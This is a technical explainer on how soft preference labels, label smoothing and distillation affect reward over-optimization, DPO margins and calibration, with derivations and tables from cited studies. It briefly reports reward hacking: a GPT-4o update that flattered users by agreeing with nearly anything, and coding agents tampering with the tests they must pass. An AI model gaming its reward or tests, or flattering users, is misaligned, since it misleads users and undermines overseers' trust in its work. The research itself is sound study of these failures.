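# Soft Preference Labels: What Distillation and Label Smoothing Research Implies for Reward Hacking and Overconfidence

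## Preference tuning, reward over-optimization and soft targets

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a language model, after the model has learned to predict text and follow instructions. People or other AI systems pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training shifts the model towards the kind of response they picked. Developers rely on it for qualities such as helpfulness and tone, which nobody can write a program to check. It remains in use, and in *Lecture 9* of a course on post-training, Lambert lists Tülu 3, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 as open recipes with reported gains from it across a broad set of skills.

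A preference label usually records only which response won, so it looks the same whether ten raters out of ten agreed or only six. Such a label is a hard target, which assigns a probability of exactly 1 to the winner and 0 to the loser. A soft target assigns probabilities in between, such as 0.7 and 0.3. Researchers who train classifiers have used soft targets for more than a decade, partly to keep networks from becoming overconfident. Models tuned on preferences have two faults that sound similar. They exploit errors in the reward that guides them, and they express more certainty than they should. Softer labels might help with both, depending on the training steps between the label and the finished model.

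### From a comparison to a reward

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a winning response w and a losing response l. To learn from many such pairs, developers assume that every response y has a hidden score, its reward r(y), and that the gap between two rewards fixes how often one response beats the other. The standard form of this assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

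P(w beats l) = exp r(w) / (exp r(w) + exp r(l)) = σ(h), where h = r(w) − r(l) and σ(h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−h))

The difference h is the margin. A margin of 0 gives w a 50% chance of winning, a margin of 1 gives it a 73% chance, and a margin of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Because these probabilities depend only on the margin, adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change them.

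A reward model is a network that estimates r. It usually starts as a copy of a language model, with an extra layer that turns the final internal state into one number. Its training loss is the cross-entropy between the label and the predicted probability, which is −log σ(h) for a hard label. This loss falls from 0.69 at a margin of 0 to 0.13 at a margin of 2 and 0.02 at a margin of 4, but it doesn't reach zero at any finite margin. Training can therefore keep lowering the loss by widening the margin, even on a pair the raters disagreed on. With a softened label, the loss is lowest at a finite margin.

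### From a reward to a policy

The language model under tuning is the policy, π, and π(y) is the probability that it produces the response y. A frozen copy of the starting model, π₀, is the reference policy. Tuning looks for the policy that maximizes

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where the average E runs over the policy's own responses. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the same responses, in units called nats. It is zero for an unchanged policy and grows as the policy moves away, and β sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for this KL penalty: it keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

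The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum over all responses that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Because the reward is inside an exponential, a modest error in it can become a very large difference in behaviour. If two responses differ in reward by 1 and β is 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds between them by e^10, or about 22,000. The reward enters only through the ratio r/β, so a change to the labels that only shrinks every reward by the same factor has the same effect at the optimum as a larger β.

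Nobody can compute Z for a real language model, because the sum runs over all possible texts. Developers therefore approach the optimum by reinforcement learning, commonly with proximal policy optimization (PPO). Best-of-n sampling is a cruder method that draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, without changing the model's weights.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and their co-authors solved the formula above for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Since Z is the same for both responses to a prompt, it cancels in the margin, and the Bradley–Terry loss becomes a loss on the policy itself:

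DPO loss = −log σ( β log[π(w)/π₀(w)] − β log[π(l)/π₀(l)] )

The term β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) is the implicit reward, so a margin in DPO measures how far the policy has moved from π₀. With β = 0.1, a margin of 1 means that the policy has changed the odds between the two responses by that same factor of 22,000. The change per token (a word or a piece of one) can still be small, because the total can spread over many tokens. For two responses of 200 tokens each, it averages 0.025 nats per token.

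### When the score rises and quality falls

In reward over-optimization, the learned reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Measuring this with human raters would take an enormous number of judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of responses labelled by the gold model. They then optimized against a proxy, using PPO or best-of-n, and scored the resulting responses with both the proxy and the gold model.

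The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed at first and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for constants that depend on the proxy, two simple curves fit the gold score:

best-of-n: d(a − b·d)
reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting height at d = a/b. Gao and his co-authors chose this form from runs with n up to 1,000, then tested it at n = 60,000, about 10 nats from the starting model, where it still predicted the score well. Larger proxies and more training comparisons gave higher peaks and gentler declines. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.

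Ordinary noise in the proxy cannot explain why the gold score falls instead of leveling off. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting on it partly selects for noise, so true quality rises less than the proxy score suggests, but it still rises. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike anything in the comparisons. For example, a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better, which held over the range of lengths in its training data, and the policy then produces answers far beyond that range. This is a problem for the case for soft labels, because they correct how strongly a reward model separates two responses that somebody compared but add no comparisons of very long answers.

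Two further findings from the experiment matter for testing a remedy. In the reinforcement-learning runs, a stronger KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the reference policy. It only made the policy settle at an earlier point on the same curve, much like stopping the run early, though the researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing different optimization methods.

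The labels were hard, so the response with the higher gold score was always marked as preferred, however small the difference. The researchers had also tried sampling labels from the gold model's probabilities, but the results were noisier. Because the hard labels left the proxies miscalibrated, the researchers rescaled the proxy scores afterwards using a validation set of soft labels. They note that rescaling could not affect best-of-n, because multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change which response scores highest.

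Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with newer models (a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion) and up to 300,000 comparisons. They proved that, under idealized assumptions, the best achievable gain grows roughly like √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Increasing K past a point set by the data therefore brings no further gain. In their best-of-n experiments, the peak gold score closely followed √(log M), which grows slowly, from about 2.5 to about 3.6 as M rises from 600 to 300,000. The evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for this exact form, since log M fits almost equally well for the smallest proxy.

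They also ran a version with labels drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, and 33.6% of those labels disagreed with the gold ranking. This means the gold model's scores gave the lower-scored response about a one-in-three chance of winning on average, which a hard label that follows the gold ranking replaces with zero. The same slow growth appeared with the random labels, though the fit was a little looser. Each sampled label is still a hard target. Averaged over many draws, it gives the same loss as a soft label, but each pair in this experiment got only one draw, so the comparison is between two kinds of hard label.

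DPO is also prone to over-optimization, although it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tuned models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related losses with seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the results with human-written summaries. The models' win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, and with a weak KL constraint most runs peaked after a quarter of an epoch. The implicit reward's accuracy in distinguishing preferred from rejected summaries had little or no relation to the policy's win rate. A better fit to preferences is therefore not enough to show that a label scheme improves the responses.

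Over-optimization has also affected a released product. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o that made it agree with nearly anything a user said, and withdrew it three days later. According to Lambert, the company had added a reward trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which outweighed the other rewards while the offline tests still looked good.

Reward hacking covers any behaviour that scores well by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing what was wanted. Gao and colleagues treat the over-optimization of reward models as a special case of it. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, contrast mathematics and coding, where a rule can check the result, with most other tasks, where a reward has to come from data. A coding agent that tampers with the tests it is supposed to pass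 is hacking its reward, and Lambert describes such exploiting of graders and test harnesses as the current form of the problem. Those rewards involve no preference labels to soften, so soft labels can affect reward hacking only where the reward comes from comparisons.

### Two ways to soften a target

Distillation takes the soft target from another model. In the version of Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, a large teacher network produces a score, or logit, z for each class, and a smaller student network learns to match the probabilities

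q(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

T is the temperature, and a higher T gives a softer distribution. Their example is a photograph of a BMW, which a good classifier will rarely mistake for a garbage truck, but far more often than for a carrot. Suppose the teacher's logits for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 10, 4 and 0. At T = 1, the BMW gets a probability of 0.997 and the other two are close to zero. At T = 5, the probabilities are 0.70, 0.21 and 0.09, so the label carries usable information about which classes resemble each other.

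The effect of soft targets can be large. Hinton and colleagues trained a speech recognizer on 3% of its usual data. It classified 44.5% of test frames (short slices of sound) correctly with hard targets and 57.0% with soft targets, compared with 58.9% for the model trained on all the data. But the soft targets came from a teacher that had seen the full training set, so they contained some information from the missing 97%. The experiment therefore shows the value of a teacher trained on more data, but it is weak evidence that softness itself helps.

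Label smoothing uses no teacher. For every example, it moves the same share of the target from the labelled answer to the alternatives. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) introduced it for image classifiers and argued that a hard target keeps pushing the correct logit further above the rest, which makes the network too confident. With a smoothing parameter of 0.1, the method gives the labelled class 0.9 and divides the remaining 0.1 equally among all K classes, including the labelled one. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) uses the same formula. For the photograph above, the label becomes 0.933 for the labelled class and 0.033 each for the truck and the carrot. On the ImageNet benchmark, which has 1,000 classes, smoothing lowered the error rate by about 0.2 percentage points.

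*Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) points out that label smoothing is a special case of distillation in which the teacher gives every class the same probability on every input.

A preference pair has only two classes. Here ε always means the probability that a smoothed label gives to the losing response, so the winner gets 1 − ε. A parameter of 0.1 in the image-classification formula then gives 0.95 and 0.05, or ε = 0.05. Distillation would give each pair its own label. A teacher with a margin of 0.85 gives 0.70 and 0.30, and one with a margin of 3 gives 0.95 and 0.05. With only one alternative, a teacher can't show which wrong answers are more plausible than others, but it can still show which pairs are close. Uniform smoothing discards that information. The label can also come directly from people. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for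 Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines a soft preference label as an estimate of the true probability that one response beats the other, obtained from the votes of several raters or from a scoring model. If seven out of ten raters prefer a response, the label is 0.7.

### Calibration, and three things called confidence

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. In the example Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 80 of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. They found that modern image classifiers were overconfident, and their explanation resembles how the reward model's loss behaves. Once a network gets nearly all its training examples right, it can lower the loss further only by raising its confidence.

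The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts n predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the size of the bin:

ECE = Σ (bin size / n) · |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a reward model judges 100 pairs. On 60 of them, its average confidence is 0.95 but it gets only 51 right, an accuracy of 0.85. On the other 40, its average confidence is 0.65 and it gets 26 right, an accuracy of 0.65. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.06. Temperature scaling, a common fix, divides all the logits by one number fitted on held-out data. It can lower the ECE substantially without changing any rankings.

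In discussions of preference tuning, "overconfidence" can refer to any of three quantities, and evidence about one is often taken for evidence about another.

A reward model's confidence is σ(h), the probability it assigns to one response beating the other. Soft labels are training targets for this probability. In DPO, the probability is computed from the policy's implicit reward, but it is still a prediction about a comparison.

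The policy assigns a probability to each possible next token. Müller and colleagues measured the calibration of such probabilities in a translation model trained with soft targets on the tokens themselves. A preference label applies to a whole response and affects token probabilities only through the optimization. A DPO policy could therefore assign a well-calibrated 0.7 probability to a response winning a comparison and still be very overconfident about the next digit in a date.

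Raters judge the confidence a response expresses in words, such as "I am certain", "probably" or "about 90%", along with the rest of the response. Lambert lists verbose, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful among the signs of over-optimization. A calibrated reward model does not prevent this. If 80% of raters prefer the assured answer to the hedged one, a perfectly calibrated reward model will predict 0.8, and a policy trained with it will learn to sound assured.

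### What a fair test looks like

Softer labels tend to produce smaller margins, and with β unchanged, smaller margins keep the policy closer to the reference. Such a policy may well look better than one optimized past the peak in true quality, but a larger β or an earlier stop would have had the same effect more simply. The test of soft labels is therefore whether they raise true quality at the same distance from the reference policy.

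To test whether soft labels only limit how far the policy moves or also change which responses the reward favours, an experimenter would train on the same pairs with hard and with soft labels, optimize both by the same method, and plot true quality against KL divergence. If both runs lie on one curve, the soft labels have only limited the policy's movement. A higher curve for the soft-label run would mean that they have changed which responses the reward favours. Best-of-n gives the cleanest test because n sets the KL divergence in advance, so only a different ranking of the candidates can change the result.

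## How a softened label limits the learned margin

A preference label acts on a model only through the margin h between the two responses, so the loss on a single pair is enough to show what softening the label changes. If the label gives the winner the probability p, the cross-entropy loss is

L(h) = −p log σ(h) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(h))

and its slope with respect to the margin is

dL/dh = σ(h) − p

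or the predicted probability minus the target. Training widens the margin while the prediction is too low, narrows it while the prediction is too high, and stops where the two agree:

h* = log(p / (1 − p))

The slope increases with h, so the loss has no other minimum. A label of 0.9 gives a margin of 2.20, and a label of 0.6 gives 0.41. For a hard label, the slope is σ(h) − 1, which is negative at every finite margin, so training never reaches a stopping point.

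The loss pulls a margin towards h* more strongly from far below than from far above. The slope can be as steep as p below h*, but never exceeds 1 − p above it. With a label of 0.9, a margin that is far too wide is therefore pulled back at most about a ninth as strongly as one that is far too narrow. If other pairs push a margin up through shared parameters, a mildly smoothed label resists only weakly.

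When a pair has a label of 0.5, training pushes its margin toward zero. In DPO, this differs from leaving the pair out, because whenever the odds between the two responses drift from their value under the reference policy, training moves them back. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* describes such updates as potentially unnecessary.

Under a hard label, the margin can grow without limit, but it grows slowly. If gradient descent acted directly on the margin in small steps, the time to grow from zero to h would be proportional to e^h + h − 1. Reaching a margin of 10 would then take about 145 times as long as reaching a margin of 5. A short run with hard labels can therefore end at moderate margins. Softening the labels changes little if training stops well before the margins approach h*.

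### Pairs with a single label

The lack of a finite target for the margin would do less harm if developers used hard labels only for pairs on which everybody agrees. In practice, a pair often has a hard label only because one person rated it. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a response that 80% of people prefer. With only a few ratings, the data can easily show that response winning every time. A single rater always produces a unanimous result, three independent raters would agree 52% of the time, and five would agree 33% of the time. Whenever the raters agree, the loss pushes the margin toward infinity, just as it would if the whole population agreed.

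This undermines the KL penalty. Since the reward enters the optimal policy only as r/β, an infinite difference in reward gives the loser a probability of zero whatever β is. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues showed the effect with three possible responses, a, b and c, and a dataset in which a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c, once each. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had converged on always choosing a, at every strength of the KL penalty they tried. They think the opposite case, in which a response appears once or twice and never wins, is more common in real data. DPO pushes that response's probability towards zero, even if the rater thought it nearly as good as the winner.

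Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of the result in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy has a separate parameter for each response. The DPO loss is then a sum of independent terms, each of which approaches zero only as its own margin goes to infinity. Their Proposition 1 states that, for any β above zero, every policy that minimizes the loss has an infinite margin on every training pair.

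According to their Corollary 1, a policy minimizes the loss if, in the limit, it gives no probability to any loser and some probability to every winner, however little. The winners' combined probability could be one in a million, with the rest on responses that are not in the data. Fisch and colleagues conclude that β can limit how fast training approaches such a solution but cannot change where it ends up.

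The assumptions are strong, since a real language model uses the same parameters for all its responses. Fisch and colleagues reply that these models have billions of parameters and usually see only one label per pair, or at most a few, so they have enough capacity to fit each pair separately. But β still has an effect in practice. In *C2-DPO*, Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025) trained Zephyr-7B, an open language model, on the public preference dataset UltraFeedback with several values of β. They estimated the KL divergence from the reference policy using 32 responses to each test prompt, and larger values of β gave smaller divergences.

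The two findings are compatible because real training runs stop while the margins are still finite. At a given margin h, the odds between the two responses have changed by a factor of e^(h/β), which is smaller when β is larger. With hard labels, how far the policy moves therefore depends on β and on when training stops. A soft label also limits the margin itself, however long training continues.

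Hard labels also give a separate reward model an infinite target. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that this causes less trouble than in DPO because developers regularize the reward model, so it falls short of the target and the policy is optimized against finite rewards. DPO skips the reward model and loses this accidental protection. A soft label puts a finite target into the loss itself. Fisch and colleagues propose a remedy that does the same by training the policy to match a reward model's scores.

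### How much movement a finite margin allows

In DPO the margin is β times the log of the change in odds, so the stopping point translates directly into a limit on how far the policy can move. As Asadi and colleagues derive, a policy that fits the label exactly has changed the odds between winner and loser, relative to the reference policy, by a factor of

(p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

| Label for the winner | Final margin | Change in odds, β = 0.1 | Change in odds, β = 0.5 |
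|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 58 | 2.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 4,800 | 5.4 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 3.5 billion | 81 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 6.1 trillion | 361 |
| 1 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

With β = 0.1, a label of 0.9 lets the odds shift by a factor of 9^10, or about 3.5 billion. A label of 0.6 allows 1.5^10, or about 58. The limit is always finite, but with the mild smoothing common in image classification, it is so loose that a policy could change drastically without exceeding it.

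A factor of 3.5 billion, spread evenly over two responses of 200 tokens each, changes the probability of each token by only 5 to 6%. Over two responses of five tokens each, it changes the probability of each token by a factor of 9. The same label therefore permits much larger per-token changes in short responses than in long ones.

If every pair has the same smoothed label and the policy fits each pair separately, the final change in odds depends only on log((1 − ε)/ε)/β. For example, ε = 0.1 with β = 0.54 gives about the same limit as ε = 0.4 with β = 0.1. Once there is some smoothing, then, anything a developer gains by adjusting ε could also be gained by adjusting β. This equivalence doesn't hold when labels differ between pairs, because the policy can then move far on a clear preference and very little on a close one.

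### Constant smoothing compresses large margins most

A model that fits each pair separately ends with the same margin on all of them, log((1 − ε)/ε), whether or not other raters would have agreed with the label. A model that has to rely on features shared by many pairs behaves differently, because it averages over similar comparisons. Suppose that responses of one kind beat responses of another kind with probability p. They then receive the label 1 − ε in a share p of the comparisons and ε in the rest, so the average label, which is also the probability the model learns, is

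p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

With ε = 0.1, a preference of 0.99 becomes 0.892, and its margin falls from 4.60 to 2.11. A preference of 0.6 becomes 0.58, and its margin falls from 0.41 to 0.32. Margins close to zero shrink by about a fifth, while no smoothed margin can exceed 2.20. Smoothing therefore nearly eliminates differences among strong preferences. The margins for 0.99 and 0.999 are 2.31 apart before smoothing and 0.08 apart after it. Raising β or rescaling the rewards would instead shrink every margin by the same proportion.

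As long as ε is below 0.5, p′ rises with p, so the favoured response in each training comparison remains the favourite, and a stronger preference still gets a larger margin than a weaker one. Rankings inferred from those comparisons can change, however. The margin between two responses that were never compared directly is the sum of the margins linking them, and softening the labels doesn't shrink all margins by the same proportion.

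Constant smoothing can reverse the ranking of two responses that raters never compared directly. Suppose four responses to one prompt have true rewards of 5 for a, 4 for c, 2 for d and 0 for b, and raters compare a with b, c with d, and d with b, many times each. With hard labels, the average labels reproduce the true margins of 5, 2 and 2, so a ranks above c. With ε = 0.1, the margin of 5 becomes 2.14 and each margin of 2 becomes 1.42. Response c now ranks first, with a reward of 2.83 against 2.14 for a, because smoothing reduces the one large margin by more than the two smaller ones combined. This couldn't happen if raters compared all pairs equally often, because the fitted rewards would then follow each response's average win rate, and smoothing preserves the order of those rates. When smoothing does change the ranking, the new ranking isn't necessarily better.

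### Smoothing as a model of labelling errors

The compression formula also describes random labeling errors. If raters prefer a response with probability p and a fraction ε of the labels then flip at random, the response is labeled as preferred in a fraction ε + (1 − 2ε)p of the records. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* uses this expression for the expected label when the flip rate is known. Smoothing a clean dataset therefore gives the same expected loss as randomly flipping a fraction ε of its labels.

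Label smoothing has a sound justification in one case, where one response in each pair really is better and annotators record the wrong one at the same rate ε for every pair. The recorded winner is then the better response with probability 1 − ε, which is the probability the smoothed label assigns. A model that fits each pair separately will therefore learn the right confidence in each label, whereas hard labels would make it certain of every label, including the wrong ones.

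If 10% of the labels are wrong, a model trained on many hard-labeled comparisons already learns a probability of 0.9 for a preference that should be certain. Smoothing with ε = 0.1 applies the same compression again and lowers the probability to 0.82. To recover the clean preference, the developer would instead have to stretch the probability learned from hard labels, p′, using p = (p′ − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

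Smoothing is also the wrong model where raters have different tastes. If 80% of people prefer one answer and 20% prefer the other, neither group has made an error, so smoothing the estimate to 0.74 deliberately biases it towards indecision. A developer may still want that bias, for example because there is too little data to trust strong preferences, but can't justify it with an error rate.

Estimates of the error rate rarely separate these cases. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that report 20 to 40% noise in preference data, with both human and AI annotators, and it counts ambiguous preferences as noise along with incorrect ones. If these figures are used directly as ε, with β = 0.1, the odds could change by a factor of up to about a million at 20% noise and 58 at 40%. A constant ε also ignores that mistakes are presumably more frequent on close pairs than on obvious ones.

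### What the label leaves unlimited

A finite target margin fixes the difference between two rewards. In DPO, this does not determine the winner's probability because, as Asadi and colleagues point out, each pair supplies one equation for two unknown probabilities. Suppose the reference policy gives the winner and the loser a probability of 0.2 each, the label is 0.9 and β is 0.1. A policy that gives the winner 0.4 and the loser about one ten-billionth fits the label perfectly. So does a policy that gives the winner 0.000004 and the loser 3.5 billion times less, which leaves more than 99.999% of the probability to responses outside the pair.

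Other losses that control only the ratio between the two responses have the same gap. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes this criticism of the finite-margin loss that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed to replace DPO's. The appendix to the Gheshlaghi Azar paper includes a case with three possible responses, one missing from the data, in which infinitely many policies minimize that loss. Cho observes in the blog post *Fixing DPO but I have a dinner reservation …* that nothing in the DPO loss makes the training responses much more probable than an arbitrary sequence of text.

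Fisch and colleagues show where the probability can go, using a very simple policy that draws every word independently of its neighbours. Trained on one pair of equal length, it shifts probability towards strings that repeat whichever word the winner uses most in excess of the loser. Softening the label doesn't prevent this. Take a vocabulary of five words, a winner "the film is good" and a loser "the film is bad". Before training, every four-word string has a probability of 0.0016. With β = 0.1, the policy that fits the label gives these probabilities:

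| Label for the winner | "the film is good" | "good good good good" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.0006 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.9998 |
| 1 | approaches 0 | approaches 1 |

Even with a label of 0.6, the winner ends up less probable than it was at the start. The softer label limits the damage only by stopping the process earlier. In a real language model, the probability of each word depends on context, so the model can make "good" more likely after "the film is" without making it more likely everywhere, but nothing in the label requires this.

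The winner's probability does fall in real models. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback with DPO. The margins grew and the model ranked more pairs correctly, but the log-probability of the preferred responses dropped substantially. Asadi and colleagues saw the same trend. To explain it, they prove that the DPO loss also follows from an objective that applies the KL penalty only to responses in the training data. Under this objective, any training response whose reward is no higher than that of the best response outside the data ends with at most 37% of its reference probability, even if it was a winner. Soft labels make the reward differences between paired responses finite, but this condition compares a training response with one outside the data, so it can hold just as easily with soft labels.

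A policy can improve even as the probability of the preferred response falls. In Chen and colleagues' training runs, the win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, first improved as the log-probability of the preferred responses fell, and worsened only when it fell further. Models trained with a penalty strong enough to prevent any fall did worse than those trained with plain DPO. The preferred response is only one of many good answers, and a policy may move to better ones. Whether it moves to better or worse ones depends on how it generalizes, which the target margin does not control.

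For a reward model, the corresponding gap is the score of responses unlike those in the training pairs, such as the overlong answers that Gao and colleagues describe. Suppose the reward model has learned to score answers by length alone, from pairs in which one answer was 50 tokens longer and won 70% of the time. The correct margin for those pairs is 0.85, so each extra token adds 0.017 to the score. An answer 1,000 tokens longer than its rival then gets a margin of 17, which corresponds to a near-certain prediction that people will prefer it. Smoothing with ε = 0.1 reduces the margin to 13, which still makes the prediction nearly certain.

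## What label smoothing does to calibration and to the ranking of errors

A finite target for the margin should make a model less overconfident, and it does so in classifiers. Müller and colleagues compared the expected calibration error (ECE) of networks trained with hard targets, with and without temperature scaling, and networks trained with label smoothing. In the table, T is the temperature and α is the smoothing parameter in the image-classification formula.

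| Task | Hard targets | Hard targets with temperature scaling | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 0.150 | 0.021 (T = 1.9) | 0.024 (α = 0.05) |
| ImageNet | 0.071 | 0.022 (T = 1.4) | 0.035 (α = 0.1) |
| English–German translation | 0.056 | 0.018 (T = 1.13) | 0.019 (α = 0.1) |

Temperature scaling did slightly better than label smoothing on all three tasks, most clearly on ImageNet, where the researchers hadn't tuned α much. A developer who only wants calibrated probabilities therefore doesn't need smoothing. Temperature scaling also preserves the ranking of preference pairs by confidence, which smoothing can change because it acts during training.

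In translation, label smoothing increased the overlap between the network's translations and human ones, even though the smoothed network gave the human translations a lower probability. Raising the temperature of the network trained on hard targets recovered only part of this improvement.

The calibration result also holds in newer language models. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, fine-tuned three open models on three instruction datasets, with and without label smoothing (α = 0.1 and α = 0), and tested them on multiple-choice questions. Smoothing lowered the ECE in every combination they report and hardly changed accuracy. For Llama 3 8B, trained on the Tulu 3 data and tested on the MMLU knowledge benchmark, the ECE fell from 0.050 to 0.012.

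The benefit shrank in the 3-billion and 1-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. Huang and colleagues explain that a model with a small internal state and a very large vocabulary can't concentrate its probability enough to become overconfident, so smoothing has little to correct. This limit should hardly matter for a preference pair, which has two possible outcomes rather than up to 256,000.

### Confident mistakes

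A low ECE doesn't guarantee that a classifier's confidence helps identify its errors. If it gets 80% of its examples right and gives every answer a confidence of 0.8, its ECE is zero, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Conversely, raising every confidence to the thousandth power would ruin calibration without changing how the answers rank by confidence, as Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*.

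Selective classification depends on how confidence ranks predictions. The system accepts a prediction if its confidence exceeds a threshold and otherwise discards it or refers it to a person. A good confidence score lets the system accept as many predictions as possible while keeping the error rate among them low.

*Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2023) had already found that several calibration methods, including label smoothing, make correct predictions underconfident and so harder to separate from mistakes. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) reported similar harm from popular calibration methods on ImageNet. Xia and colleagues studied label smoothing alone, on larger tasks. They trained a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and a vision transformer (ViT-S-16) on ImageNet, and a third network to label every pixel of street scenes. They varied only α between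 runs and left out training techniques that alter the labels in other ways.

Smoothing slightly lowered error rates when the models accepted most of their predictions. As the confidence threshold for accepting a prediction rose, the smoothed models had higher error rates than the models trained on hard targets, and more smoothing widened the gap. To keep the error rate within 1% on ImageNet, every smoothed model had to reject nearly all its predictions.

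The researchers then mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes, which the networks fitted less well. For each network, they accepted the 10% of predictions with the highest confidence, or 9,088 images. The table gives the number of errors among them.

| α | ResNet-50: errors | of which sketches | ViT-S-16: errors | of which sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 168 (1.8%) | 74 | 125 (1.4%) | 35 |
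| 0.1 | 470 (5.2%) | 296 | 260 (2.9%) | 102 |
| 0.2 | 774 (8.5%) | 549 | 357 (3.9%) | 161 |
| 0.3 | 905 (10.0%) | 647 | 548 (6.0%) | 294 |

At α = 0.1, a common setting, the number of confident errors nearly tripled in ResNet-50 and doubled in the transformer. Most of the additional errors were on sketches. If reward models behave the same way, this is a problem for preference tuning, because optimization moves the policy towards responses unlike those in the reward model's training comparisons.

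### Why smoothing disturbs the ranking

Xia and colleagues explain the damage by comparing the gradients of the two losses. For a prediction with a probability e of being wrong, smoothing adds

α(1 − e) − α/K

to the gradient of the top logit, where K is the number of classes. A positive value pushes the logit down. Take two ImageNet predictions with the same confidence, one with a 95% chance of being right and the other with a 30% chance. With α = 0.1, the additional downward push is 0.095 on the first and 0.030 on the second. Smoothing therefore holds the top score down more when the prediction is likely to be right.

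A gradient shows the direction of training but not where it ends, so the explanation needs support from trained networks. Xia and colleagues found such support in a ResNet-50 trained with label smoothing. Among its predictions with the same top probability, the wrong ones tended to have higher top logits. There was little difference in the network trained on hard targets.

This pattern makes a repair possible through logit normalization, a method from earlier work by Cattelan and Silva. The method subtracts the average logit from all the logits, divides the largest result by the p-norm of the whole set, and uses that as the confidence score. For the same top probability, a higher top logit then gives lower confidence. Xia and colleagues chose p on validation data, and the method brought the smoothed models close to the hard-target ones without retraining. It made little difference to the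 hard-target models. Some confident mistakes remained, including a large mislabelled region in one street scene.

### Does the explanation hold for preference pairs?

The answer here is a derivation from the loss, since the experiments above used classifiers. For a single recorded pair, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) show in *GRAM* that the smoothed loss equals the Bradley–Terry loss plus ε·h. Smoothing thus adds a constant downward push of ε to the recorded winner's margin. Now suppose that raters prefer response a to response b with probability p. The push lowers a's margin over b in a share p of the comparisons and raises it in the rest, so on average it is

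εp − ε(1 − p) = ε(2p − 1)

Xia and colleagues' formula gives the same result for two classes, with α = 2ε. At ε = 0.1, the push is 0.098 for a preference of 0.99, 0.02 for a preference of 0.6, and zero for an even split. If the model favours a but most raters prefer b, the push changes sign and smoothing reinforces the mistake.

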